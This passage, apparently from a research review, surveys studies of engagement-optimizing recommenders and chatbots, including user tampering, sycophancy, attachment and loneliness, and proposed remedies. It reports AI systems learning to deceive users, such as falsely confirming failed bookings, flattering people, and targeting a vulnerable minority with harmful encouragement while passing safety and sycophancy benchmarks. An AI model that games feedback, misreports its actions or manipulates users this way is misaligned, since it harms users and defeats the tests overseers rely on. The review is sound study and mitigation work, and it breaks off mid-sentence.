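*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) looked for this kind of gap among real users. In February 2023, 806 people installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts Twitter's engagement-based ranking had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and said, for each post, whether they wanted to see more like it.

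The ranked posts expressed more anger than the chronological ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24). Among political posts alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Participants liked the ranked posts only slightly better overall (0.06), and they wanted the ranked political posts less than the chronological ones (−0.18). Yet in Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the platform with the ranking switched on.

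Ranking by what people say they want has problems too. Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's roughly 20 posts by their survey answers. The re-sorted feeds were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because they contained fewer posts from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. But with so few posts to choose from, there may have been little civil material from opponents to promote.

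The audit shows a ranking that exploited reactions people already had. It can't show whether the ranking changed those reactions, because it captured each timeline at a single moment. Participants felt worse about their political opponents right after reading the ranked posts (0.17 standard deviations), but the audit didn't test whether the feeling lasted. The chronological timeline also isn't a perfectly neutral baseline, because earlier recommendations helped determine whom people followed.

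### A recommender that polarized simulated users

Researchers first showed in simulations that a recommender can learn to change its users. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines *user tampering* as changing people's opinions through recommendations to raise long-term engagement. The paper's test compares a recommender's learned policy with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. If the two differ in any situation, the recommender is exploiting user tampering.

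In their simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. The researchers built in one way for users to change, loosely based on studies of polarization. Posts from the opposing side make a partisan user more likely to click on posts from her own side, up to a 75% chance. They trained the recommender with Q-learning to get clicks and gave it no information about the users' leanings or this effect.

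With left-wing users, the recommender used roughly the first quarter of the session to infer their leaning. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked. After that it showed them left-wing posts. If it shows the strong-left user seven right-wing posts in place of left-wing ones, it loses about 2.1 clicks. With 15 posts still to come, it will gain more clicks than it lost if the right-wing posts raise her chance of clicking a left-wing post from 40% to more than 54%.

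The recommender used the same strategy on right-wing users, with left and right swapped. It showed centrists centrist posts because it had no useful way to change them. The strategy also generalized to users whose preferences had not appeared in training.

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the trained recommender with a simple rule that recommends at random for ten posts and then sticks with whichever source has done best. The rule earned about as many clicks. A company would therefore have lost few clicks by avoiding the harmful policy, but training repeatedly arrived at it. The recommender changed the preferences of simulated users, whom the researchers had designed to be changeable in exactly this way. The simulation doesn't show how easily a commercial system could find such an effect in real people, where it would be weaker and harder to distinguish from noise.

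Since then, some production recommenders have adopted longer-term objectives. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes one for Pins, as Pinterest calls its posts. Ideally, the system would optimize for users coming back and staying active within a set period after a recommendation. As a substitute, it predicts what a user will do after opening a Pin and credits that Pin with the later activity, a chain the engineers call a "rabbit hole". A lasting change in a user's interests could raise this score, but so could better guesses about interests she already had.

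### Training a chatbot on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what a chatbot would learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models simulated the users and rated the replies. After each round of conversations, training made the chatbot more likely to give replies like the best-rated ones and less likely to give replies like the worst-rated ones. The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model that initially behaved well in nearly all the conversations.

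Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a flight or a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that users couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when they were told about the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. In therapy-style chats, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who were looking for permission. When users asked whether to try something risky, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead. In political conversations, it learned to agree with even the most extreme views.

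At first, every simulated user gave ratings that encouraged such replies. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would give a low rating to a chatbot that encouraged a relapse. The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into a vulnerable minority, who rated harmful encouragement highly, and a majority who did not. The background text implied that the vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions.

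Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to give everyone else sensible advice. A model that can distinguish the two groups gains good ratings from the vulnerable users without losing any from the other 98%, who would be annoyed by the same replies. The result didn't depend on the hint about gullibility, and the effect showed little sign of fading as the vulnerable group shrank.

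Williams and colleagues expected ordinary safeguards to fix this, and they were surprised when most did not:

- They mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. The harmful behaviour barely decreased, although the model's scores on safety benchmarks improved.
- They had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.
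- They ran public tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity. The chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model.

The chatbot exploited weaknesses that the researchers had written into its users. It also changed what some of them decided to do, but the experiment didn't measure whether their values changed. The longest conversations had only two exchanges. When the team tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and produced no significant extra harm, so the study provides little evidence about slow manipulation over months.

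### What real users' ratings did to two products

Meta's experiment with heart reactions used real people's ratings and produced milder behaviour. The version of the chatbot that gained 28% more hearts also lost 16% on Meta's measure of helpfulness. A version that gave hearts less weight in training gained 9.7% more hearts and lost 4% on helpfulness. Han and colleagues found that replies became more cheerful without becoming longer, and ended with about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

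The model also started saying goodbye more often. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The share of replies with the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the most heavily trained version sometimes said it turn after turn while the user was still typing. Goodbyes drew hearts because of this habit, and it seems unlikely that they made anyone want the chatbot more. Han and colleagues note that they might even reduce long-term use.

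The GPT-4o update of April 2025 reached far more people, since ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal from thumbs ratings and adjustments to memory and the use of recent data. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial by itself, but believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

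As well as praising people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the launch that something was slightly off. But the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, its other evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, so OpenAI followed the users' feedback and released it.

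OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This weighting would penalize flattery that people tire of, but not a chatbot that changed what satisfied them, as the assistant in Alice's case does.

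OpenAI released several changes at once, so its account doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The account describes a model that, for a few days, flattered people and amplified their existing moods. Whether this changed anyone's values is unknown.

### Do people approve of replies that mislead them?

Williams and colleagues had to assume that some people reward harmful replies. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) have since checked this against 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgements with the chatbot's, or lead her to act against her own values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

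A separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations came with thumbs ratings. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. But when users had acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it, ratings were far below average. This makes sense if users give a thumbs-down only for harm they have noticed, since someone who still believes a false claim has no reason to rate it badly.

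These ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply, but they make the central assumption of Williams and colleagues more plausible. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. That is less than the 2% figure, but the two figures count different things. Whether someone seems to be in crisis also doesn't reliably show whether they would give bad advice a bad rating.

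Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, sampled up to 32 replies to each, and had the reward model choose among them. The replies it chose were disempowering about as often as the sampled replies overall. Using this model would therefore not have corrected the preference for disempowering replies found in users' ratings, though it showed no such preference itself.

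Conversation length could be a worse signal than approval. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. After a chatbot misrepresented its sentience, the rest was more than 50% longer. The romance may not have caused the extra length, since people who want a romance with a chatbot probably talk to it for longer anyway. Either way, a reward model fitted to such logs could learn to favour these messages.

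### How much flattery comes from feedback

Some evidence supports the idea that people's approval causes sycophancy in general. Most chatbots go through *preference training*, which uses people's choices between pairs of replies. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) measured how far the rewards learned from these choices lean towards agreeing with the user. Across several models and datasets, this lean predicted the direction in which behaviour changed after training.

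Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that most of the sycophancy in three open models was present before preference training. They tested the models after each stage of training, using benchmarks for caving in to pushback, echoing the user's opinions and protecting the user's self-image. When the models had learned only from general text and example conversations, they already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. OLMo 3's score for echoing opinions did rise from 81.8% to 93.5%, but this happened after preference training, in a stage that rewards verifiably correct answers.

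The two findings are compatible. A reward that favours agreement will push a model towards it, but the effect can be small compared with what the model has already learned. Yang and colleagues studied preference training on fixed datasets rather than a product that learns from its own users' ratings, so their results don't rule out that the thumbs signal made GPT-4o more agreeable.

Whose preferences go into the data also matters. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated warranted agreement from agreement with claims that should have been corrected. In votes by users on Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models, the winning reply was more agreeable than the losing reply 28% of the time and less agreeable 20% of the time. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap grew to 23 percentage points. In a dataset from annotators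 in five countries, chosen to capture diverse values, the gap was slightly negative.

The largest effect that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured required no training. When they placed a profile of the user directly before her question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. OpenAI had also seen ChatGPT's memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase.

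Some of what these benchmarks count as sycophancy may only be politeness. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) used a language model to rewrite human comments in a more receptive tone while keeping their conclusions. The rewrites kept the original verdict on whether a person was in the wrong in 97.9% of cases, yet sycophancy scores rose sharply. One of the benchmarks Yang and colleagues used counts emotional validation and indirect advice as signs of sycophancy, so it may have the same problem.

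Tests for manipulation are no easier to interpret. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that the rate at which frontier models manipulated others varied widely with the scenario and the wording of the prompt. The highest rates occurred only when the instructions explicitly permitted manipulation, which instructions in deployed products don't usually do. A model that ranked well on one task did not reliably rank well on another. Even a broad set of tests would miss the problem in a chatbot like the one Williams and colleagues trained, unless it included the few users whom the chatbot had learned to treat differently.

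## What repeated use does to people's wanting, liking and habits

Simulated users can show what an optimizer learns, but measuring how repeated use changes a person requires real people. A basic requirement is that people learn from online rewards as reinforcement learning predicts. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) tested this on more than a million posts by about 4,000 people. It treated each post like a rat's press on a lever and each "like" as a reward.

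### Likes and the next post

Their model predicts how long a person waits before posting again. Posting again at once takes effort, because she has to find and upload another picture. Waiting costs her the likes she could have been collecting, and this cost is higher if her posts usually get many likes. A simple formula with these properties gives the cost of a gap of length τ as

$$\text{cost}(\tau) = \frac{C}{\tau} + \bar R\,\tau$$

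where C is her sensitivity to effort and $\bar R$ is her average rate of reward. The cost is lowest at $\tau = \sqrt{C/\bar R}$, so if likes come in four times as fast, the best gap is half as long. She doesn't have to work this out. In the model, a reward prediction error after each post adjusts both the gap and her estimate of $\bar R$.

This model described about 70% of the 2,039 Instagram users better than one in which each user has a stable average gap between posts, regardless of likes. Users posted again about 18% sooner (roughly eight hours) when their average reward was high than when it was low. Each 1% rise in average reward went with a 0.34% shorter gap, somewhat less than the 0.5% that the simple formula implies. On three forums about fashion and gardening, where people have less reason to post for money, gaps were 8% to 18% shorter when rewards were high.

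Something else, such as a holiday, could have produced both the likes and the extra posts. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could share memes whenever they wanted during a 25-minute session. Participants thought the likes came from other users, but the researchers assigned them, giving each post 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. Participants waited 10.9% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes.

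A platform that decides how many people see a post can therefore influence how soon its author posts again. But we can't tell from faster posting whether she values, craves or enjoys it more. One group of users hardly responded to likes, and users with many followers seemed to get less from each like. Lindström and colleagues say their data do not show whether heavy use is addictive.

### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

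In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure wanting and liking separately. They adjusted how much relationship-seeking behavior a chatbot showed, such as making jokes, claiming to have its own feelings and experiences, and acting invested in the user.

The team did this with a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that they added to the internal activity of a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, as it processed text. They trained the vector on pairs of replies so that adding it made the model more likely to give the relationship-seeking reply, and subtracting it made the other reply more likely. A multiplier, λ, set the strength and direction, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest). Written instructions would have been easier, but users can talk a model out of them. When simulated users asked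 for a different style, models with written instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered models moved by less than a quarter of a point.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five values of λ, to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again a month later.

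The researchers measured liking by having participants rate how engaging and likeable the model was after each conversation. They measured wanting as *separation distress*, by having participants rate once a week how strongly they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. All scales ran from 0 to 100.

In the first session, people rated the warm models (positive λ) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (negative λ). By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold models rose by 0.19, so less than half of the change came from people tiring of warmth.

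Separation distress, by contrast, rose by about 2 points a week in every group, and it rose faster the warmer the model was. It was 6 points higher with warm models. People who had used warm models were also nearly 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no such effect a month later.

Liking and attachment both peaked at moderate warmth, around λ = 0.5, and the warmest model put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 language models from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer ones showed more relationship-seeking behavior. The median model released in 2025 was about as warm as λ = 0.28, so ordinary products are already closer to the peak than to either extreme.

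The team then estimated a trend in liking and a trend in wanting for each participant.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23% of people whose wanting rose while their liking fell match the pattern Robinson and Berridge describe in addiction. One extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm model rather than a cold one, or roughly 25% of people with warm models compared with 21% with cold ones. Most people who showed it with a warm model would therefore probably have shown it with a cold one too. The difference was larger, at one extra person in 11, between people who discussed emotional topics with a warm model and people who discussed politics with a cold one.

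After a month, people who used warm models did not differ measurably from those who used cold ones on questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness, wellbeing and social ties. Warm models improved people's mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 points more than cold ones, but this benefit shrank with repetition. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

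People who discussed emotional topics for a month were no worse off than people who had only one session, so that last result doesn't mean that emotional conversations did harm. Those who discussed politics for a month were slightly better off than the single-session group. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people who had emotional conversations missed out on the benefit of doing something else. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long trial or the single session, and people who sign up for a month of daily conversations may differ from those who sign up for one.

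After a month with a warm model, people were also about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are really conscious. A single session did not have this effect. If a person's cognitive state θ includes her beliefs, then a fixed chatbot shifted θ in four weeks, in a way she might or might not endorse.

### Does sadness at parting measure wanting?

Separation distress is a conscious feeling, which incentive salience need not involve, and a person can be sad that something is over simply because she enjoyed it. Most of the rise in distress also came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. Students might give similar answers in the last week of an evening class they enjoyed.

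The 23% figure has another weakness. Kirk and colleagues sorted people by whether each trend pointed up or down. Their statistical method pulls a person's trend towards the group average when their answers are noisy, and the average trend in separation distress was upwards. Someone with no clear trend in separation distress would therefore tend to count as wanting the chatbot more. This problem affects both the warm and cold model groups, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than the percentage itself.

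The effects were also small. Distress rose an extra 0.61 points a week for each added unit of warmth (λ). Between the coldest and warmest models, that adds up to less than 4 points from the first week to the last.

Kirk and colleagues also measured behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either leave immediately or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot. About 44% said goodbye, and the odds were twice as high as after a single session, though this comparison is again not randomized. Within the month-long trial, people were about as likely to say goodbye to warm models as to cold ones, partly because many users of the coldest model said goodbye, some perhaps only out of politeness.

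A more direct test of wanting is whether people come back when nobody pays them to. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, asked 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. In a survey four weeks after the study ended, 62% of respondents from the word-game group said they had kept playing, while 22% of those from the chatbot group said they had kept using Replika. Only six of the 65 chatbot respondents were still using it at the time of the survey.

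This is evidence against a strong, lasting pull on the average person. Wordle may be unusually hard to compete with, though, since it offers a new puzzle every day and takes only a few minutes. The study was also too small to show much about a vulnerable minority, the kind of group Robinson and Berridge's theory is about. If one person in fifty developed compulsive use, a group of 65 would contain only one or two.

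Guingrich and Graziano found no overall effect on loneliness or social health. After one and two weeks, chatbot users reported a stronger desire for company and support than people playing word games, but the difference was gone by the third week. A chatbot that made people want company would also make them want to use it more, unless they turned to friends instead.

### Flattery and the value of other people

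A person may also use a chatbot more because the alternatives have become less appealing. In the toy model of a viewer and her feed, this is a fall in U, the value she places on doing something else. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of such a fall.

A three-week study divided 1,364 American adults into four groups. In three of them, each person had twelve conversations with a version of GPT-4o that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, depending on the group. The fourth group had no chatbot. The conversations were about questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where agreement could do some harm.

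People who used the agreeable chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. Their preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than that of people who used the neutral chatbot. The agreeable chatbot's users were also less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7). They spent no less time with others, so U may have fallen without any change in their social lives, at least within three weeks.

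Ibrahim and colleagues think the agreeable chatbot raised the standard by which participants judged their friends. Participants who used the neutral chatbot felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. Among those who used the agreeable one, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. This explanation is less certain than the drop itself, because the researchers randomized which chatbot people used but not how well understood they felt. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, flattery in a single conversation did not make users think worse of the people they were in conflict with, which was another possible explanation.

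The two trials found opposite trends in how well understood people felt. In Ibrahim's trial, people felt slightly better understood by the chatbot over the weeks, even though it kept no memory of them. In Kirk's, this feeling declined in every group, and faster with warm models. The trials used different models, topics and measures. Agreeing with someone also differs from acting like a friend, although Kirk and colleagues found that a higher λ made their model more sycophantic too.

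People seem to prefer the agreeable version when they have a choice. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, and 54.6% picked the agreeable one to continue with. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) similarly found that people trusted a sycophantic model more and thought they were more likely to use it again, but became less willing to repair a conflict they had discussed with it. Its evidence for dependence is what people said they would do, which is weaker than evidence that they actually returned.

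### Habit and self-control

A person can keep opening an app without craving it or enjoying it much, just because she usually opens it while waiting for a bus. Allcott and colleagues, who ran the experiment that paid people to cut their social media use, define digital addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems. On this definition, they attribute about a third of social media use to addiction. Participants showed signs of habit formation, since their use stayed lower after the payments stopped, and of self-control problems, since their use fell substantially when an app let them limit their future screen time.

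That estimate is a share of use and doesn't measure how many people are clinically addicted. Suppose everyone planned to spend 40 minutes a day on an app and actually spent an hour. A third of all use would then come from self-control problems, but a doctor might not diagnose anyone with addiction.

In research from 2025 on 1,204 American adults, Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood argue that most heavy Instagram use is only a habit. Addiction usually involves a cluster of symptoms, including cravings, withdrawal and continued use despite harm, according to Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025). For one part of the research, they surveyed an approximately representative sample of 380 Instagram users. Nearly 20% of participants felt addicted, but fewer than 2.5% met the criteria on a clinical scale for being at risk, according to Anderson's summary in Caltech Magazine's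 *#SoCaltech*. He expects the true share of addicts to be smaller still, because a professional would not diagnose everyone at risk.

Anderson and Wood also think the word "addiction" does harm. Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its "addictive" nature* (2025) reports their view that people who wrongly believe they are addicted find self-control harder and feel guiltier. They suspect this belief has been encouraged by media coverage that often talks of addiction. If they are right, surveys that ask people whether they are addicted partly measure their exposure to that coverage.

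This argument doesn't settle whether an optimizer is doing damage, though there are good reasons to take it seriously. A person who regularly scrolls for longer than she meant to has a problem by her own standards, whatever a clinical scale shows. A feed can also learn to build habits as well as provoke cravings, and its logs would look much the same in either case. Even 2.5% would be 25 million people for every billion users.

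A habit in the strict sense doesn't depend on what the reward is currently worth, whereas a craving should get stronger when someone is bored or lonely. Lindström's participants posted more slowly when likes became scarce, so their posting was not a habit in this sense. Opening the app may be one, because it takes less effort than posting and people do it far more often.

### People who say they are addicted to chatbots

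Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments about addictive chatbot use. Some users got lost in role-play, some became attached to a chatbot as a companion, and others could not stop asking it questions. In all three cases, the researchers saw the appeal of a chatbot that, like a genie, gives people exactly what they want for almost no effort. Users reported symptoms familiar from other addictions, including relapse after they tried to stop and conflict with the rest of their lives.

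Product design may make it harder for people to leave. Shen and colleagues report that Character.AI, a role-play and companion service, warned people who were deleting their accounts that they would lose, among other things, "the love that we shared".

The researchers found these accounts by searching for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", so nearly everyone in the sample already saw the problem in those terms. The posts can show how such use feels to people who write about it, but not how common it is. Shen and colleagues present their findings as evidence that chatbot addiction is a distinct condition. They acknowledge that some critics see too little evidence that it disrupts people's lives, but anonymous posts are unlikely to convince those critics.

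*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that existing scales of AI dependence did not match participants' own reports of whether they were dependent. Those who considered themselves dependent used chatbots several times a day, while the others used them several times a week. Frequency of use and growth in use appeared to be better indicators than session length. A company that watched only for very long sessions could therefore miss many people who are worried about their own use.

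The closest official diagnoses are for gaming. American psychiatry's manual lists nine criteria for internet gaming disorder and requires at least five within 12 months. The World Health Organization's classification requires loss of control, growing priority over other activities and continued use despite harm, typically over 12 months. A four-week trial is too short to show that anyone met the WHO standard. Kirk and colleagues call rising wanting with falling liking a "dependency" profile, but this describes only the direction of two trends. They say that severe dependency involves pursuing something despite harm, and that their findings look more like time lost to a pastime that did people no good.

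### Loneliness that comes before the chatbot

Heavy chatbot users tend to be lonelier than other people, but lonely people also have more reason to use a chatbot. In the toy model, a lonely person starts with a low U and perhaps a high gain κ, so she will use the chatbot more than other people even before it has changed her.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with 981 people. They randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. These conditions made no significant difference. But participants could use the chatbot for longer than the required five minutes a day, and those who used it more were lonelier, spent less time with other people, and showed more emotional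 dependence and problematic use. Since participants chose how much to use it, some could have used it more because they were already lonely.

Loneliness and socializing both fell very slightly across the whole trial. Guingrich and Graziano point out that every group used a chatbot, so these declines may only reflect changes in the wider population over the same month.

Longer studies also link chatbot use to loneliness but don't settle which causes the other. One, reported by 404 Media, checked in with more than 2,000 people every quarter for a year and linked greater chatbot use to greater loneliness. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, which it attributes to less contact with other people. Following the same people over time helps to establish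 what came first. But nearly two thirds of the original participants were missing from the second survey, and an event such as a divorce could both isolate people and lead them to use a chatbot.

Experiments avoid this problem by deciding who uses a chatbot. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC News, 2026) describes one in which 296 first-term university students spent two weeks texting a random fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only texting with another student reduced loneliness, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. The researchers had expected the chatbot to help about as much as texting a student.

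*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a much larger experiment, a four-week study of more than 12,000 French adults, which found that conversations with a chatbot may leave people lonelier even if they enjoy them. If that result holds up, loneliness is partly an effect of chatbot use as well as a cause, so each could increase the other. The trials by Kirk's team and by Guingrich and Graziano found no effect on loneliness, so any effect is probably small for most people or depends on the chatbot and how people use it.

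### When only the person learns

The AI systems in Kirk's and Ibrahim's trials did not learn from the participants. Kirk and colleagues kept each participant's λ the same all month. Ibrahim and colleagues used a single version of GPT-4o and deleted the chat history after every session. These trials therefore measure how people respond to a fixed policy, but not what happens when the person and the system learn from each other.

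Kirk's memory condition went slightly further, because that chatbot could adapt to what a participant had told it. Participants noticed the memory, rating it 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for chatbots without memory. It had little effect on liking, attachment or health, but nobody had trained the chatbot to use what it remembered to raise a score.

Kirk's results suggest that a trained optimizer with the same control, scored on users' ratings of how engaging it was, would favor a warm style over a cold one after the first session and still after the twentieth, since warm models kept a lead of 4 points. A longer horizon would weaken this preference without reversing it, at least within a month. If the lead kept shrinking at the same rate, it would disappear after about 11 more sessions. An optimizer scored on return visits might instead search for the dose of warmth that made each person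 most attached, which could differ from the average peak near 0.5.

To measure what the full loop adds, researchers could update one group's chatbot on that group's own responses, give a second group a chatbot trained on other people's responses, and let a third group keep the original model. Any difference between the first two groups would come from the system learning about the particular people it talked to. The study would need about 400 people in each group to detect an effect as small as those in Ibrahim's trial. Kuaishou's comparison of two versions of its video recommender, one of which trained partly on reactions to its own recommendations, has a similar structure and far more users, but it recorded only their behaviour.

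## Ways to remove the incentive or protect the person's learning

An optimizer can raise its score by changing what a person expects from it, how strongly she wants it, or how appealing her alternatives are. A remedy that prevents one of these changes may still allow the others. Designers can change the score or the response signal it is based on, users can protect themselves, and developers and lawmakers can set rules.

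### Predicting how a feed would change its users

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose forecasting how a recommender would change people's preferences before anyone uses it. They train a neural network on logs of the items that users saw and the ones they picked. From a user's history, the network estimates her current preferences. Nobody can observe those directly, so a formula turns the estimate into a prediction of her next choice:

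$$P(\text{picks } x) \propto e^{\beta\, x \cdot u}$$

The list of numbers x describes an item, u describes her preferences, and x · u measures how well the two match. The number β sets how reliably she picks the better match. If β is 1 and a slate holds a cooking clip with a match of 1 and a news clip with a match of 0, she picks the cooking clip 73% of the time. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the choices in the logs.

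The network can then simulate the user. At each step, a new recommender offers some items, the simulation samples a choice, and that choice is added to the history for the next step. The old recommender may already have changed existing users' preferences, so another network estimates their initial preferences from their behaviour.

Deciding which preference changes are bad is harder. Carroll and colleagues penalize departures from two reference points they consider fairly safe: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences she would have developed with random recommendations, which they call *natural preference shifts*. The new score adds up the value of each chosen item according to her current preferences and both sets of reference preferences.

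Suppose a feed has drawn a viewer towards angry political clips. She now values one at 0.9, but she would have valued it at 0.1 originally and at 0.2 after random recommendations. She would value a cooking clip at 0.6 in all three cases. Ranking by ordinary engagement puts the political clip first. The new score adds the three values, so it ranks the cooking clip first, by 1.8 to 1.2.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose preferences were directions on a circle. Users drifted towards preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy. Users whose preferences pointed in some directions also chose more predictably. This made them easier to please, so a recommender could gain by shifting users' preferences in those directions. The table shows the total value of the chosen items, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs, for recommenders that trained directly on these users.

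| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender changed what people liked, then pleased them with items they would have found worthless at the start. The penalty largely fixed this, but engagement fell by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that loss slight, though a company that depends on engagement might disagree. When the recommenders were trained on the neural network's imitation of users instead, engagement fell by 14%.

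The network ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the scores of the harmful ones. For the unpenalized recommender that trained on the imitation users, it estimated a total of 7.17 across the three measures, when the true total was 3.36. For the penalized one, it estimated 15.15, close to the true 15.52. The method therefore seems better suited to comparing two feeds than to certifying that a feed is safe.

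The estimator can also miss changes in how often she opens the app, because the simulated user always picks something and can't leave. If a feed raised her gain κ for opening the app, or if her friends stopped phoning and U fell, she would visit more often but might choose the same clips, and the estimator would show no shift if she did. Adding "leave" to the options would help, but the network would then need data on what she did instead.

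### Ignoring rewards that come through the person

An optimizer that is penalized for changing someone can still score higher by doing so if the gain is large enough. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt try to remove that gain from the score altogether.

In one example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. A path-specific agent scores every plan as if the person would stay put whatever the agent did, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way round. If the person falls in by accident, the path-specific agent takes the short way, because it scores plans from where the person is now.

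If *a* is the system's action, *ā* a default action, and Z the part of the world that the system should not use as a means, the two scores are

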